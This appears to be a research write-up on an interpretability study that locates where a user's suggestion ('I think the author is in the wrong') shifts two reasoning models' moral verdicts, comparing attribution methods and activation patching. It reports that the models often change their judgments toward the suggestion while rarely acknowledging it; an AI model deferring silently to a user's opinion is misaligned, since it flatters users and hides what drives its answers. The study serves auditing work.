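*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used attribution to find where an unacknowledged influence acts in reasoning models. The models read real accounts of moral conflicts and judged whether each account's author was in the wrong. Half the prompts included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." This lowered agreement with the community's verdict from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B, and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, Gemma acknowledged it in 4 and DeepSeek in 113, based on a keyword search followed by manual checking.

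Im and colleagues measure the suggestion's effect at each token of a fixed response. They run the model on that response twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each point. They keep the response fixed because responses vary between runs, so it is hard to isolate the suggestion's effect by comparing two of them.

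They then train a small network $F$ that edits the residual stream at a middle layer,

$$h'_j = h_j + z_j, \qquad z_j = F(h_j),$$

where $h_j$ is the stream at token $j$. The edits should make the model, given one prompt, produce the probabilities it would give with the other. Recovery is the share of the original divergence that the edits remove. If they reduce it from 0.20 to 0.15, recovery is 25%. For DeepSeek, the trained edits recovered 47.8%. When Im and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead, recovery was only 20.4%, and for Gemma it was negative. An edit that brings activations closer to their target can thus move the model's behaviour further away.

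Attribution then divides the reduction in divergence among the edits at different tokens. Im and colleagues used integrated gradients with 16 steps between no edits and the full edits. To check the scores, they removed individual edits and measured how much the divergence changed. For each response, they tested the five edits with the highest scores and five random ones. The table gives the median rank correlation between an edit's score and the effect of removing it, with the size of the edit as a control.

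| Score | Gemma-4-E4B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated gradients predicted the effects moderately well, and better than the size of the edit alone did. Testing the highest-scoring edits makes the method look more accurate than it is, and the correlation was lower when Im and colleagues included every token in a few responses.

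RelP clearly fails here, in a setting where the model doesn't mention the influence and a good attribution method would be most useful. One possible cause is that Im and colleagues computed RelP's coefficients with no edits in place, but measured each effect by removing one edit while the others stayed. If the edits interact, coefficients from that starting point will miss this, whereas integrated gradients sample the whole path. The comparison does not include an ordinary gradient from the same starting point, which would show whether the LRP rules or the starting point caused the failure. The metric is also a divergence over many tokens, which is very different from the single logit difference on which RelP had done well.

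Integrated gradients gave its highest scores to unexpected tokens. In Gemma, many were indentation, line breaks and formatting marks in the response, or words in the final question, such as "wrong". A four-space indent scored in the top 5% of tokens in 29.5% of its occurrences. In DeepSeek, words from the question were more prominent, and "wrong" scored in the top 5% in 34.1% of its occurrences.

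These scores describe the trained edits, which may not follow the route the suggestion takes in the unedited model. Im and colleagues therefore tested the locations with activation patching. They removed the edit network and replaced the model's activations at the question and filler tokens with those from the other prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. The patches they tried recovered about 2 to 8 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens. In one Gemma response, removing the suggestion's influence this way made the model more likely to write that an author felt "guilt" after receiving an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious".

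The patches confirm that the suggestion acts partly through these tokens, but more than 80% of its effect remains unexplained. Some of the result is unsurprising because the question immediately follows the suggestion in the prompt. The influence on indents and line breaks is more informative because someone reading the response would see nothing there.

The method also depends on knowing what to look for. Im and colleagues had written the suggestion and could run the model without it. Zhong and colleagues' agents started with a list of ten fields that included the answer. An auditor who doesn't know what influenced a model has neither a list of candidates nor a second prompt with the influence removed.
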